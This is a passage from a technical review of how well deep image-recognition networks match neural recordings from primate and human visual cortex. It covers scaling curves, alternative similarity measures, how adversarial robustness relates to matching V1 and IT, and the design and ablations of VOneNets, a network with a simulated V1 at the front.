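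Surveys of finished networks have a built-in weakness. A network from 2023 differs from one from 2015 in its size, design, training pictures and training procedure, and often in the resolution of its input, so it is hard to tell which of these goes with a worse IT score. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided much of this by training over 600 networks themselves. They varied the size of the networks and gave them anything from one picture per category to the whole of ImageNet or EcoSet, a collection with more everyday categories. They then fitted curves to the scores, one for neural alignment averaged across areas and one for agreement with behaviour:

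$$S_{\text{neural}}=0.48-0.55\,\tilde C^{-0.16}\qquad S_{\text{behaviour}}=1-1.4\,\tilde C^{-0.06}$$

$\tilde C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, divided by $10^{13}$. According to these formulas, going from $10^{19}$ to $10^{20}$ operations raises the neural score from about 0.42 to 0.44 and the behavioural score from 0.39 to 0.47. With unlimited computing, the behavioural score would approach 1 and the neural score would stop at 0.48. Extra computing improved the match to behaviour most, then to IT, V4, V2 and V1. Adding training pictures helped more than enlarging the networks, and networks that learned without labels levelled off in the same way.

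None of these curves turns downward, and results for networks trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection, fell close to them, so a plateau is more likely than a decline. Gokce and Schrimpf did not include the web-scale collections of captioned pictures that some networks in the 2025 survey were trained on, so a decline might still appear with those. If it does, the cause could be the extra data or the training recipe rather than accuracy itself.

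Small differences in score among the best networks may not mean much. *Only Brains Align with Brains* reports that, when linear prediction is used to score matches to recordings of human brain activity, the best networks match almost every region of a person's visual cortex at least as well as another person's visual cortex does.

### Comparing decisions instead of firing rates

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, did find a decline, but they used a different measure, decision variable correlation, which tests whether the same pictures are ambiguous for two systems.

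To compare a monkey's neurons with a network on two categories, such as cars and planes, the analyst reduces the neurons' responses to 25 dimensions and finds the direction in this space that best separates the cars from the planes. A picture's position along that direction is its decision variable, which measures how car-like rather than plane-like the neurons' response to it is. The analyst does the same with the activity in the network's last layer before the output, then correlates the two sets of positions separately for cars and for planes. If the analyst pooled the two categories, any two systems that separated cars from planes would correlate strongly just because both were correct. The final value is the average correlation over both categories in every possible pair.

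Noise lowers any such correlation, so Qian and colleagues split each monkey's neurons, and each network's units, into two halves and calculate

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{\text{cross}}}{r_{\text{self}}}$$

where $r_{\text{cross}}$ is the geometric mean of the correlations between each half of one system and each half of the other, and $r_{\text{self}}$ is the geometric mean of the correlations between the two halves of the same system. If the halves of each system correlate at 0.60 and halves of different systems at 0.30, the corrected value is 0.50.

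The measure doesn't fit the network to the monkey's neurons, so a network cannot score well just because a regression found a lucky combination of units. But the measure leaves out anything in the responses that doesn't help separate the categories. Neurons in IT may carry plenty of information about an object's position or the size of its image, and matching that information doesn't raise a network's score.

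Qian and colleagues applied the measure to the standard recordings, with V4 and IT combined. The two monkeys correlated with each other at 0.57, while 43 networks trained on ImageNet averaged 0.29. The more accurate of these networks tended to have lower values ($r=-0.70$). Thirteen networks trained on larger or multimodal collections averaged 0.24. The decline was much steeper than in the surveys based on regression.

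The choice of layer may partly explain Qian and colleagues' result. Regression surveys normally test many layers and keep the best, but Qian and colleagues always used the last one before the output. In a very accurate network, that layer may be closely adapted to ImageNet's thousand categories, and an earlier layer might still resemble IT. The result is therefore better evidence about how networks reach their final answers than about whether they contain IT-like features in any layer.

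### Robustness and V1

The case that networks that predict neurons better are also more robust began with V1. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues compared 30 ImageNet-trained networks. They measured how much of the variance each network explained in the usual recordings of V1 responses to textures and noise, and how accurate each network remained under white-box attack.

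The attacks were extremely weak. The $\ell_\infty$ attack could change each pixel value by at most 1/1020 of the full brightness range, a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. The team chose attacks this weak so that ordinary networks would differ in accuracy, since stronger attacks bring nearly all of them close to zero. They averaged each network's accuracy over this attack and two others that measured the size of the change differently.

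Across the 30 networks, the correlation between V1 explained variance and accuracy under attack was 0.85. Three of the networks had undergone adversarial training. They lost little accuracy under attack and explained more V1 variance than any of the others. Without them the correlation was still 0.73, so they account for only part of the relation. Differences in accuracy on unaltered pictures don't explain it either, because dividing each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on those pictures raised the correlation to 0.94.

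With attacks four times as strong, the correlation was still 0.82, but this probably reflects mostly the gap between the three adversarially trained networks and the 27 ordinary ones, which barely differ from each other in accuracy at that strength. The overall pattern still led Dapello and colleagues to build the VOneNets, networks with a simulated V1 at the front.

Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, also found that robust networks predict macaque V1 better, and they tested a possible explanation. If the dimensions of a population's responses are ranked from most to least variance, and the variance of the $n$-th dimension falls roughly as $n^{-\alpha}$, a large $\alpha$ means that the many minor dimensions carry little activity. In theory, a system with an $\alpha$ near or above 1 should be less sensitive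 to small changes in its input, because fine detail in the image cannot change its responses much. Kong and colleagues found an $\alpha$ of at least 1 in both mouse and macaque V1.

### Robustness and the later areas

The results are less consistent beyond V1. In their 2023 survey, Linsley and colleagues found that the 15 robust networks predicted IT no better than the others, and wrote that adversarial training "made no difference". Qian and colleagues tested nine adversarially trained networks and found an average decision variable correlation with V4 and IT of 0.27, slightly below the 0.29 for ordinary networks. The nine networks correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.69, although their designs differ. Adversarial training thus seems to lead networks towards a common solution that, on this measure, differs from the monkeys'.

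Some evidence, however, links adversarial training to greater similarity to IT. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) describes a search for the best network model of IT, using recordings of neural responses to 12,000 ImageNet photographs. The candidates included versions of ResNet50 adversarially trained with different perturbation budgets. The version with a budget of 2 scored highest on linear prediction, on an overall measure of similarity, and on a test with altered images. As the training budget grew, the layer most similar to IT moved deeper into the network.

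Gokce and Schrimpf gave some of their ResNets ten additional rounds of adversarial training. This improved the networks' alignment about as much as the curves for ordinary networks would predict for the same amount of extra computing.

In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) fitted 38 networks to V4 neurons in three macaques using pictures of objects on natural backgrounds. They then tested the predictions on more pictures of that kind and on synthetic patterns that don't resemble any object. ResNet50's predictions correlated above 0.6 with the real responses at 85% of the recording sites for object pictures, but at only 38% for synthetic patterns. Adversarially trained networks often generalized much better to the synthetic patterns. However, a network's degree of robustness did not predict how well it generalized, and neither did its score on any of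 the usual tests of object recognition on unfamiliar kinds of picture.

### 118 networks and 106 benchmarks

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness: Are More Human-Like Models More Secure?*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) took the broadest approach. They started with the 197 networks publicly available through Brain-Score and removed those that would not load or did not produce ImageNet labels, as well as seven VOneNets on which their attack software would not run. This left 118 networks, with scores on 106 benchmarks. These include neural and behavioural benchmarks, and engineering benchmarks that measure performance on distorted or unusual pictures.

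They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. One of the four works without gradients, so it can expose a network that looks robust only because its gradients are uninformative. They tested three $\ell_\infty$ limits, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Average scores were poor predictors of accuracy under attack. The average over all neural benchmarks explained at most 13% of the variance in that accuracy (a correlation of about 0.36). The behavioural average was significantly related to it only at the smallest attack budget, where it explained 7.1%. The engineering average explained the most, up to 27%.

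The correlation with robustness varied greatly between individual benchmarks. Among the neural ones, the V1 and V2 scores on Freeman and colleagues' textures stood out because they correlated strongly and positively with robustness, even at the largest budget. The same was true of several engineering benchmarks that reward a network for classifying pictures by shape when shape and texture conflict, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. Many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness at the two larger budgets.

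Comparing 106 benchmarks at three budgets gives 318 correlations, some of which would be high by chance. The V1 result is more trustworthy than most because Dapello and colleagues had already reported it with fewer networks and a different attack. But both teams used the same 102 neurons, so the result has been replicated across networks but not across monkeys or pictures.

Hoak and colleagues suggest that the successful benchmarks are all sensitive to texture, but this seems too loose because the benchmarks use texture differently. The conflict pictures test whether a network relies on texture or shape to recognize objects. The V1 and V2 benchmarks use pictures of textures to test how well a network predicts neurons' responses, regardless of how it recognizes objects.

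### Why the surveys disagree

The comparisons differ in several respects at once:

| Comparison | Area | Pictures | Measure | Do robust networks match better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dapello and colleagues | V1 | Textures and noise | Regression | Yes |
| Hoak and colleagues | V1 and V2 | Textures and noise | Regression | Yes |
| Ren and Bashivan | V4 | Objects, then synthetic patterns | Regression | Often, on synthetic patterns |
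| *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* | IT | 12,000 photographs | Regression and others | Yes, with a suitable training budget |
| Linsley and colleagues | IT face patches | 28 photographs | Regression | No |
| Qian and colleagues | V4 and IT | Objects on unrelated backgrounds | Decision variable correlation | No |

Attack strength is the least likely explanation. The smallest budget that Hoak and colleagues used is the same as the $\ell_\infty$ budget of Dapello and colleagues, and the V1 relation holds under stronger attacks in both surveys. Linsley and colleagues and Qian and colleagues compared groups of networks trained in different ways and did not correlate their scores with performance under attack. The 15 robust networks of Linsley and colleagues also include some trained to resist noise, which does not guarantee that they resist adversarial examples.

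The choice of measure matters. Even within V1, *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) reports that adversarial training made two networks much better at predicting responses but worse at matching how V1 neurons are tuned, for example in how they react to what surrounds their receptive field. The low values for decision variable correlation may therefore be compatible with a gain in neural predictivity. A robust network could predict more of IT neurons' responses without matching them more closely on which cars look like planes. But the choice of measure cannot be the whole explanation, since Linsley and colleagues used regression and also found no gain.

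The effects of brain area and image type are the hardest to separate, because the V1 results come from textures and noise and the IT results come from photographs or rendered objects. Brain area could matter because adversarial changes are faint patterns spread across the image. V1 neurons respond to small local patterns, so resistance to such changes would plausibly show up there.

The argument that the pictures matter seems at least as good. In ordinary photographs many features occur together, so a network that depends on the wrong ones can still predict a neuron well. Unnatural pictures break up these combinations. That would explain why Ren and Bashivan saw the advantage of robust networks when they switched to synthetic patterns, even though the neurons were in V4. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026) found something very similar in human hearing. *Neural prediction decorrelation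 reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy* compared a robust and an ordinary network as models of the auditory cortex. The two showed no visible difference with natural sounds, but with sounds designed to make their predictions diverge, the robust network was substantially better in every region tested.

The 2022 result for IT does not fit this account, because it comes from ordinary photographs. Perhaps 12,000 photographs can reveal an advantage that 28 cannot. A cleaner test would compare the same robust and ordinary networks on V1 and IT with the same pictures, which none of these surveys does. The recordings by Papale and colleagues cover V1, V4 and IT with the same photographs, so they would allow this comparison for ordinary photographs. Extending it to unnatural pictures would require showing such pictures to the same animals.

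### What a correlation across networks cannot show

Even the strong V1 correlation does not show that resembling V1 makes a network robust, because something else could cause both. For example, a network that responds mainly to coarse patterns would be less sensitive to faint pixel-level changes. It might also predict V1 neurons better if other networks respond to finer detail than those neurons do. Any other similarities to V1 would then contribute nothing to its robustness.

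The number of networks also overstates the amount of evidence, because a survey of 30 networks may contain only about ten separate designs. ResNet50 and ResNet101, for example, share a design, a training set and most of a training recipe, so they are not independent cases. The tiny p-values reported with these correlations are calculated as if every network were independent. Qian and colleagues found that networks of the same family resemble each other much more than networks of different families.

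A correlation also depends on which networks exist. Yamins and colleagues found a strong positive correlation among networks that could barely do the task, and Linsley and colleagues found a negative one among networks that do it as well as people. Both can be correct, because they cover different ranges of accuracy. Neither correlation is enough to predict what would happen to a given network if someone made it more accurate by a new method. The harmonizer shows that such a method can depart from the trend.

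Two networks can have the same neural predictivity score and be fragile in quite different ways, because the score averages over many pictures, while an adversarial example exploits one particular direction of change. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) compares networks that predict human brain activity equally well and looks for the small image changes that alter each network's predictions most. These changes were largely different from one ordinary network to the next, while robust networks shared more of them.

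## What a good neural score leaves undetermined

A high neural predictivity score means that some weighted sum of a network's units rises and falls with a neuron's responses. Many different networks can meet this condition, so we can infer little from the score about what else a network contains.

### A perfect score from the wrong units

Suppose that pictures of cups vary in three independent features with equal variance: how tall the cup is for its width ($a$), how curved its sides are ($b$), and how coarse the background texture is ($t$). Two IT neurons respond only to the cup:

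$$y_1=2a+b\qquad y_2=a-b$$

A network has three units, and the background affects all of them:

$$u_1=a+t\qquad u_2=b-t\qquad u_3=t$$

Given enough pictures, a regression will find that $y_1=2u_1+u_2-u_3$ and $y_2=u_1-u_2-2u_3$. The background cancels out, so the network predicts both neurons perfectly. A network with only two units, one for $a$ and one for $b$, would get the same score.

Representational similarity analysis without fitting would distinguish these networks. Two pictures of the same cup against different backgrounds produce identical responses in the neurons and in the two-unit network, but different responses in the three-unit network.

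A network with a perfect neural score can also be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. The three-unit network's output layer can use different weights from those the regression found. If it relies on $u_3$, an attacker can change the background texture until the network stops answering "cup", without changing the predicted response of either neuron.

In real layers, with thousands of units and limited pictures, a regression cannot find every useful combination. Ridge regression penalizes large weights. Along each principal component of the layer, it multiplies the weight that an ordinary regression would find by

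$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+k}$$

where $\lambda$ measures how much the layer varies along that component across the pictures and $k$ is the strength of the penalty. The regression thus makes almost full use of components along which the layer varies a lot and nearly ignores the others. The score depends both on how the layer's variance is spread and on whether the neuron's response lies along the large components. Abdulkadir Canatar and colleagues worked this out in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023). As Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, summarize the result, different combinations of the two can produce similar accuracy.

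### Nine networks after fitting

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, measured how much of the match between network and brain comes from fitting. Their data come from people rather than macaques. The 24 volunteers viewed 62 pictures of faces, objects and places on a grey background during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). This method tracks changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of brain tissue that each contain many neurons.

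The nine networks had between 8 and 201 layers. The team used a flexible form of representational similarity analysis. They reduced each layer to 100 principal components, calculated how different every pair of pictures was along each component, and weighted the components so that the combined differences came as close as possible to those in human IT. They then weighted the layers in the same way and tested the result on new people and new pictures. For comparison, they also left out the weighting of components, and they repeated everything with untrained networks, whose weights are random. On average, the networks accounted for these shares of the explainable variance in human IT:

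| | Components not fitted | Components fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | 12% | 21% |
| Trained networks | About 20% | 48% |

Fitting an untrained network helped about as much as training it, and the two together helped far more than either alone. Storrs and colleagues conclude that training on ImageNet gives networks features that matter in IT, but not in the proportions found there. They illustrate this with two imaginary edge-detecting networks, one with equal numbers of units for every orientation and the other with most of its units tuned to a single orientation. Both contain the same features, so reweighting can make them equivalent, but without reweighting they make very different predictions about which pictures evoke similar responses in V1.

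Fitting also removed most of the differences between designs. Before fitting, 8 of the 36 pairs of trained networks differed more in their match to IT than one would expect from the variation between people, but none did afterwards. MobileNet, the worst match of the nine networks when untrained and unfitted, became the best after training and fitting.

The same networks could also match V1, although V1 and IT respond very differently to the 62 pictures. Researchers often cite the correspondence between early layers and V1, and between late layers and IT, as a sign that networks resemble the ventral stream. In these networks, that correspondence appeared only after fitting. Without fitting, the trained networks best matched V1 59% of the way through their layers and IT 56% of the way through. Fitting moved these points to 48% and 70%.

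Networks may tie only because a test with 62 pictures and noisy fMRI data can't distinguish them. Storrs and colleagues claim only that these pictures and data reveal no clear discrepancy between the best fitted networks and the brain. All nine networks also use layers of local filters, and this shared design may matter more for predicting IT than their differences.

### Untrained networks with equal scores

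An untrained network is a useful control because it has the same layered design as its trained counterpart but has learned nothing from pictures. If it scores as well as the trained network, the score is no evidence that training made the network more brain-like. Training did raise the score in Storrs and colleagues' data, but Nakamura and colleagues looked at cases in which it made almost no difference.

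They used fMRI responses of eight people to 515 natural photographs, in areas from V1 to human V4 but not in IT. In a space with one axis per voxel, each photograph is a point. The team split the repeated showings of each photograph in two and looked for the directions in this space along which one half reliably predicts the other. The first three directions carried 88.6% of the total weight on average. They then predicted the same area's responses from a network, or from another person's brain, and measured how far the predictions covered each direction:

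$$\text{coverage}_j=\lVert Q^{\top}u_j\rVert^2$$

Here $u_j$ is the $j$-th reproducible direction, and the columns of $Q$ span the response patterns that the network or the other brain can predict. The value is 1 if the direction lies entirely within those patterns and 0 if it is at right angles to them. Predictions from other people's brains scored 0.96 for the leading direction and a weighted average of 0.87 for the leading ten.

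The team found 29 pairs of networks in which the trained and untrained versions of the same design differed in accuracy by no more than 0.01. In 23 of these pairs, the difference in average coverage was larger than in 90% of the equally accurate pairs of human brains. The trained version had higher coverage in 21 of those 23.

Networks that differ greatly in coverage can have the same accuracy, presumably because accuracy averages over voxels. A network that captures a few dominant directions very well can then tie with one that captures more directions less well. It is unknown what the extra directions represent, and Nakamura and colleagues do not interpret individual directions. The result may not carry over to IT, since random local filters plausibly do better in early areas than in late ones.

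### Testing the method on a known answer

Researchers who compare networks with a brain don't know which network is really the most similar, so they can't check whether their scoring method picks the right one. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, created a case with a known answer by using a network in place of people.

Their study concerns human behaviour, not neurons. It starts from about 4.5 million judgements in which people saw three of 1,854 photographs and picked the odd one out. To predict these choices from a network, the analyst takes the activity $X$ of its last representational layer, transforms it with a matrix of fitted weights $W$, and calculates the similarity of every pair of photographs:

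$$S=(XW)(XW)^{\top}$$

The odd one out should be the photograph that is not part of the most similar pair. The probability of choosing photograph $i$ from $i$, $j$ and $k$ is

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{S_{jk}/T}}{e^{S_{ij}/T}+e^{S_{ik}/T}+e^{S_{jk}/T}}$$

where $T$ controls how random the choices are. Avitan and Golan set it so that simulated choices varied as much as real ones. A person's answer matches the most common answer among other people only 67.8% of the time.

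The analysis fitted 20 networks to the human judgements, then used each one to generate a set of artificial judgements. For each set, it reset all 20 networks to their original layers, fitted them to the artificial judgements, and tested them on photographs left out of the fit. If the method worked, the network that had generated the judgements would always predict them best.

With a few thousand judgements for fitting, the network that had generated them was correctly identified less than 20% of the time, where guessing would give 5%. With 100,000 judgements the figure was still below half, and with 4.2 million it was below 80%. Limiting every network to 500 principal components, so that all had the same number of weights to fit, didn't help. Even whether the judgements came from a convolutional network or a vision transformer was correctly identified only about 70% of the time.

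The errors were systematic. One version of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, often scored best when another network had generated the data. The networks that the analysis most often failed to identify tended to be those whose original similarities were furthest from people's, which fitting had to change most. This is probably because the analysis penalizes $W$ for departing from a simple rescaling of the original layer. When a network needs a large change, fitting has to recover that change from the artificial judgements despite the penalty, while a rival that started closer to people needs less change. Networks whose fitted activity spread over many dimensions were also harder to identify.

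Less flexible fitting made the right network easier to identify but predicted the human judgements much less accurately. Under the most flexible fitting, several networks came close to the noise ceiling and none was significantly better than all the others. Researchers who choose a fitting method for its high scores may therefore choose one that makes the networks hard to tell apart.

Avitan and Golan caution that we cannot infer from their results how large this problem is for neural data, because an odd-one-out choice carries far less information than the responses of many neurons. They also describe an easier test by Yena Han and colleagues, who in 2023 used noiseless activity from one network in place of brain recordings. Linear regression identified most but not all of the networks. The problem is harder in one respect with a real brain, because none of the candidates produced the data.

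### Predicting the network from the neurons

The toy network explained 100% of the neurons' variance, but in the reverse direction the neurons can explain an average of only 33% of the variance of the network's units. The two neurons determine both features of the cup, since $a=(y_1+y_2)/3$ and $b=(y_1-2y_2)/3$, but they carry no information about the background. They can therefore explain half the variance of $u_1$, half that of $u_2$ and none of that of $u_3$.

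*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) introduced this backward test and applied it to macaque IT. The monkeys saw 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images of objects such as bears, cars and apples, according to York University's *Rethinking brain like artificial intelligence* (2026). Networks that explained about half the variance of IT responses often contained units that IT responses could not predict. Predictions from one monkey's neurons to another's worked about equally well in both directions.

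The units that IT predicts well also seem to matter more for behaviour. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025) reports that these units were better than the poorly predicted ones at predicting how well people and macaques tell objects apart.

Muzellec and Kar interpret the asymmetry as a real mismatch between networks and IT, and the symmetry between monkeys supports this interpretation. But electrodes sample only a tiny part of IT, so some of the unpredictable units might have counterparts among unrecorded neurons. Two monkeys with electrodes in similar places could still predict each other equally well, because their recordings would probably miss much the same neurons.

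Reverse predictivity also depends on a network's adversarial robustness, among other properties. This fits the toy case, in which an attacker could change a unit that the neurons don't predict without affecting any predicted neural response. It does not show that real attacks work mainly through such units. Testing that would require measuring which units change most under attack and checking whether IT neurons predict them.

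Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) tried to reduce the asymmetry in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They also used macaque IT recordings, taken from 168 sites. They trained a ResNet50 without labels and added a penalty that raised a layer's $\alpha$, the exponent that Kong and colleagues studied in V1. A higher $\alpha$ means that variance falls more steeply across the layer's dimensions. With the highest exponents, IT explained an average of 29% of the variance in the network's units, up from 12%.

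The abstract describes the cost to forward prediction as modest, but the reported numbers suggest a larger one. The paper combines the two directions in a harmonic mean,

$$\text{BPI}=\frac{2R_{\text{fwd}}R_{\text{rev}}}{R_{\text{fwd}}+R_{\text{rev}}}$$

which rose from about 20% to 31%. If those averages belong together, the variance that the network explained in the neurons fell from more than 40% to about a third. The penalty also concentrated the layer's activity in fewer dimensions. Part of the gain may therefore have come from removing activity that IT couldn't predict, without adding anything that IT has and the network lacked.

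### When measures disagree

Networks that do well on one measure of brain-likeness don't reliably do well on others, which suggests that the measures don't all capture one underlying quantity. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?*, by Jannis Ahlert and colleagues, compared 80 networks on 69 neural and behavioural measures. The average correlation between two measures was 0.198, and some correlations were negative. The two networks with the highest overall Brain-Score at the time ranked 71st and 75th on the neural part alone.

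The ranking of networks depends heavily on how the measures are combined. Behavioural scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the overall score and neural scores for 33% (the two shares overlap). When Ahlert and colleagues averaged each network's ranks instead of its scores, the new order correlated at only 0.47 with the old one.

The low correlations between measures suggest that alignment has several dimensions, assuming every measure is sound. Noise would also lower the correlations, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because related measures, such as those for V4 or those for IT, agreed with each other better than with the rest. It is hard to explain why a network's ability to predict odd-one-out judgements correlated more strongly with its V1 scores than with its IT scores or other behavioural scores.

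*Only Brains Align with Brains* tests networks using the differences between brain areas. Larissa Höfling and colleagues analysed fMRI recordings of ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second videos. They compared one person's V1 with every visual area of another person and found that the pattern of high and low similarity across areas was much the same from person to person. A network layer that resembles V1 should show the same pattern. It should match higher areas less well than V1, because those areas respond to more complex features.

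Few of the 47 networks came close, and none reproduced the patterns across areas as well as one person's brain reproduces another's. The V-JEPA 2 networks, trained on video without labels, had the highest overall scores, yet their patterns across areas were unlike those of most brain areas. Under linear prediction, they matched V1 and higher areas about equally well. A layer can do this if it contains many kinds of features and the regression uses different ones for each area, as in the toy case.

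This test is stricter than the brain-to-brain standard in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. The best networks already meet that standard in almost every area under linear prediction. Höfling and colleagues argue that high scores may be enough to choose a tool for predicting brain activity, but that claims about how the brain computes need stronger evidence.

Stricter fitting has its own risk, because it might miss ways in which a network resembles visual cortex. Ren and Bashivan point out that the standard method assumes that one layer corresponds to one brain area, which may be too restrictive. Allowing several layers per area could reveal real similarities, but it would also give the regression more features to fit with.

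### Prediction and controlled experiments

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues raise a more general objection in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). They argue that predicting responses to a large set of pictures does not test hypotheses about which features produce the responses. In ordinary photographs, cup-shaped objects tend to have smooth, shiny surfaces. Suppose a neuron responds only to shape, a network responds only to surface texture, and the two features correlate at 0.8 across the pictures. Without noise, the network would explain 64% of the variance in the neuron's responses to those pictures, but none of it on pictures in which shape and texture vary independently.

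Psychologists usually deal with this by changing one feature while holding the others fixed. Bowers and colleagues claim that networks account for almost none of the findings from such experiments on human vision, and that researchers should try to explain those findings instead of competing for the best predictions. Their argument applies equally to human imaging and macaque recordings. *Only Brains Align with Brains* also argues that claims of brain-likeness usually rest on correlations and that researchers rarely test them causally.

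Some of the standard data are partly controlled. The macaque IT pictures have random backgrounds, which rule out predictions based on scenery. But each object keeps its own shape and surface, so the pictures don't separate the effects of those two features.

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper with replies. James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and others involved in Brain-Score answer in *Let's Move Forward* (2023) that Bowers and colleagues offer no alternative model, and that a shared platform can add more comparisons between models and people. Tal Golan and colleagues (2023) reply that neural networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis. A network can make a prediction for any picture, including the artificial ones used in psychology experiments, so each failure helps researchers build a better network. Felix Wichmann, Simon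 Kornblith and Robert Geirhos take a middle position in *Neither Hype nor Gloom Do DNNs Justice* (2023). They expect many current failures to be temporary, and they want models that both predict and explain.

These replies are a good defence of using networks in vision science, but they don't justify inferring shared features from a high score on existing pictures. Adding controlled experiments to Brain-Score would help only if people looked at those results separately, because failing a decisive test of shape perception barely lowers a network's average over dozens of benchmarks.

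Avitan and Golan recommend choosing pictures on which the candidate networks make different predictions. This would separate networks that tie on ordinary photographs, but it might not reveal an error they all share. If every candidate relied on texture, they might all make the same prediction for a picture of a cup with a furry surface, in which case the method would not select it. A researcher who suspected this would have to include the picture deliberately.

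## Putting a simulated V1 at the front of a network

In a survey of networks, Dapello and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between how much of the variance in V1 responses a network explained and its accuracy under attack. They then tested more directly whether resembling V1 makes a network robust, by replacing the first stage of several networks with a simulation of V1, the VOneBlock, and training the rest in the usual way. These networks, called VOneNets, were much more robust to small adversarial changes. But most of the gain depended on random noise in the block, and that noise hardly affected how well the block predicted V1 neurons.

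### Inside the VOneBlock

The VOneBlock follows a classical description of V1 neurons, in which a neuron filters a patch of the image, a nonlinear step turns the result into a firing rate, and the number of spikes varies randomly around that rate. Training doesn't change the block's filters.

Each one is a Gabor filter, a patch of light and dark stripes that fades out towards its edges:

$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y}\exp\!\left[-\frac12\left(\frac{x'^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{y'^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right)\right]\cos(2\pi f x'+\varphi)$$

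Here $x'$ is the distance across the stripes and $y'$ the distance along them. The spatial frequency $f$ is the number of stripe cycles per degree of the visual field, and the phase $\varphi$ determines where the light and dark stripes fall. The size of the patch depends on $\sigma_x=n_x/f$ and $\sigma_y=n_y/f$, so $n_x$ and $n_y$ give its size in stripe cycles. For example, a filter with $f=2$ and $n_x=0.5$ has a $\sigma_x$ of a quarter of a degree, or 7 pixels, because the network's 224-pixel-wide image represents 8 degrees of the visual field.

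Dapello and colleagues drew the filters' settings at random from distributions that physiologists had measured in macaque V1. The orientations and spatial frequencies follow measurements that Russell De Valois and colleagues published in 1982, and the sizes and shapes follow Dario Ringach's from 2002. Only the phase is equally likely to take any value. The resulting filters vary much more in size and stripe width than those an ordinary network learns. They cover 25 by 25 pixels, compared with 7 by 7 in ResNet50.

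The block has 512 channels, each of which applies one filter to one of the image's three colours. Half of the channels imitate simple cells and half imitate complex cells. If $x$ is the image and $*$ stands for sliding the filter across it, their responses are

$$S=\max(0,\;G_{\varphi}*x)\qquad C=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{(G_{\varphi}*x)^2+(G_{\varphi+\pi/2}*x)^2}$$

A simple channel responds strongly when the edge of the cup lines up with the filter's stripes and may stop responding if the edge moves by half a stripe cycle. A complex channel combines two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. As the edge moves, one filter's response grows while the other's shrinks, so the combined response changes much less.

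The last step adds noise. The block first rescales its activity to the spike counts of real V1 neurons, which average 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds when there is a stimulus and 0.073 when there is none. It then adds random noise whose variance equals the response $R$:

$$\tilde R=R+\sqrt{R}\;\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

At the average response, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.324}$, or about 0.57 spikes, which is nearly twice the response. The later layers therefore have to combine many units to get a reliable signal. Real spike counts are whole numbers, but sampling whole numbers would break the gradients that a white-box attack needs and make the network look more robust than it is. The Gaussian noise in the formula avoids this, and it stays on during training and testing.

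VOneResNet50 is a ResNet50 in which the VOneBlock replaces the first convolution and the normalization, nonlinearity and pooling that follow it. The block produces 512 feature maps of 56 by 56 positions, but the next part of ResNet50 takes 64 maps, so a trained layer in between converts the 512 values at each position into 64 weighted sums. The rest of the network learns from labeled ImageNet photographs, without adversarial examples.

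### Robustness without adversarial training

Dapello and colleagues compared VOneResNet50 with an ordinary ResNet50 and two specially trained versions of ResNet50. One was adversarially trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The other was trained on images with noise designed to confuse the network and on images repainted in the style of paintings. The white-box score is the average accuracy under six attacks, with two strengths for each of three measures of perturbation size. The corruption score averages over 15 kinds of image damage, such as blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity.

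| Network | White-box attacks | Corruptions | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 16.4% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| ResNet50, adversarial training | 52.3% | 32.3% | 62.4% |
| ResNet50, noise and style training | 17.3% | 52.6% | 74.1% |
| VOneResNet50 | 51.1% | 40.0% | 71.7% |

VOneResNet50 did almost as well under these attacks as the adversarially trained network, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 9 percentage points higher. Training it did not require running an attack at every step. Adding the simulated V1 also improved AlexNet and CORnet-S.

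The overall improvement on corrupted images is small because large losses on some types of corruption partly offset large gains on others. Accuracy rose from 47.0% to 63.3% on pixelated images but fell from 43.6% to 30.1% on foggy ones. People recognize objects quite well through moderate fog, so the simulated V1 made the network less humanlike in that respect.

### Removing parts of the block

The team then trained six variants of VOneResNet50, each with one part of the block removed or changed. The table shows how much each variant's accuracy differed from the full version's, in percentage points.

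| Change to the VOneBlock | White-box attacks | Corruptions | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform instead of measured filter settings | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| No filters with high spatial frequency | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No filters with low spatial frequency | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Simple channels only | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Complex channels only | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

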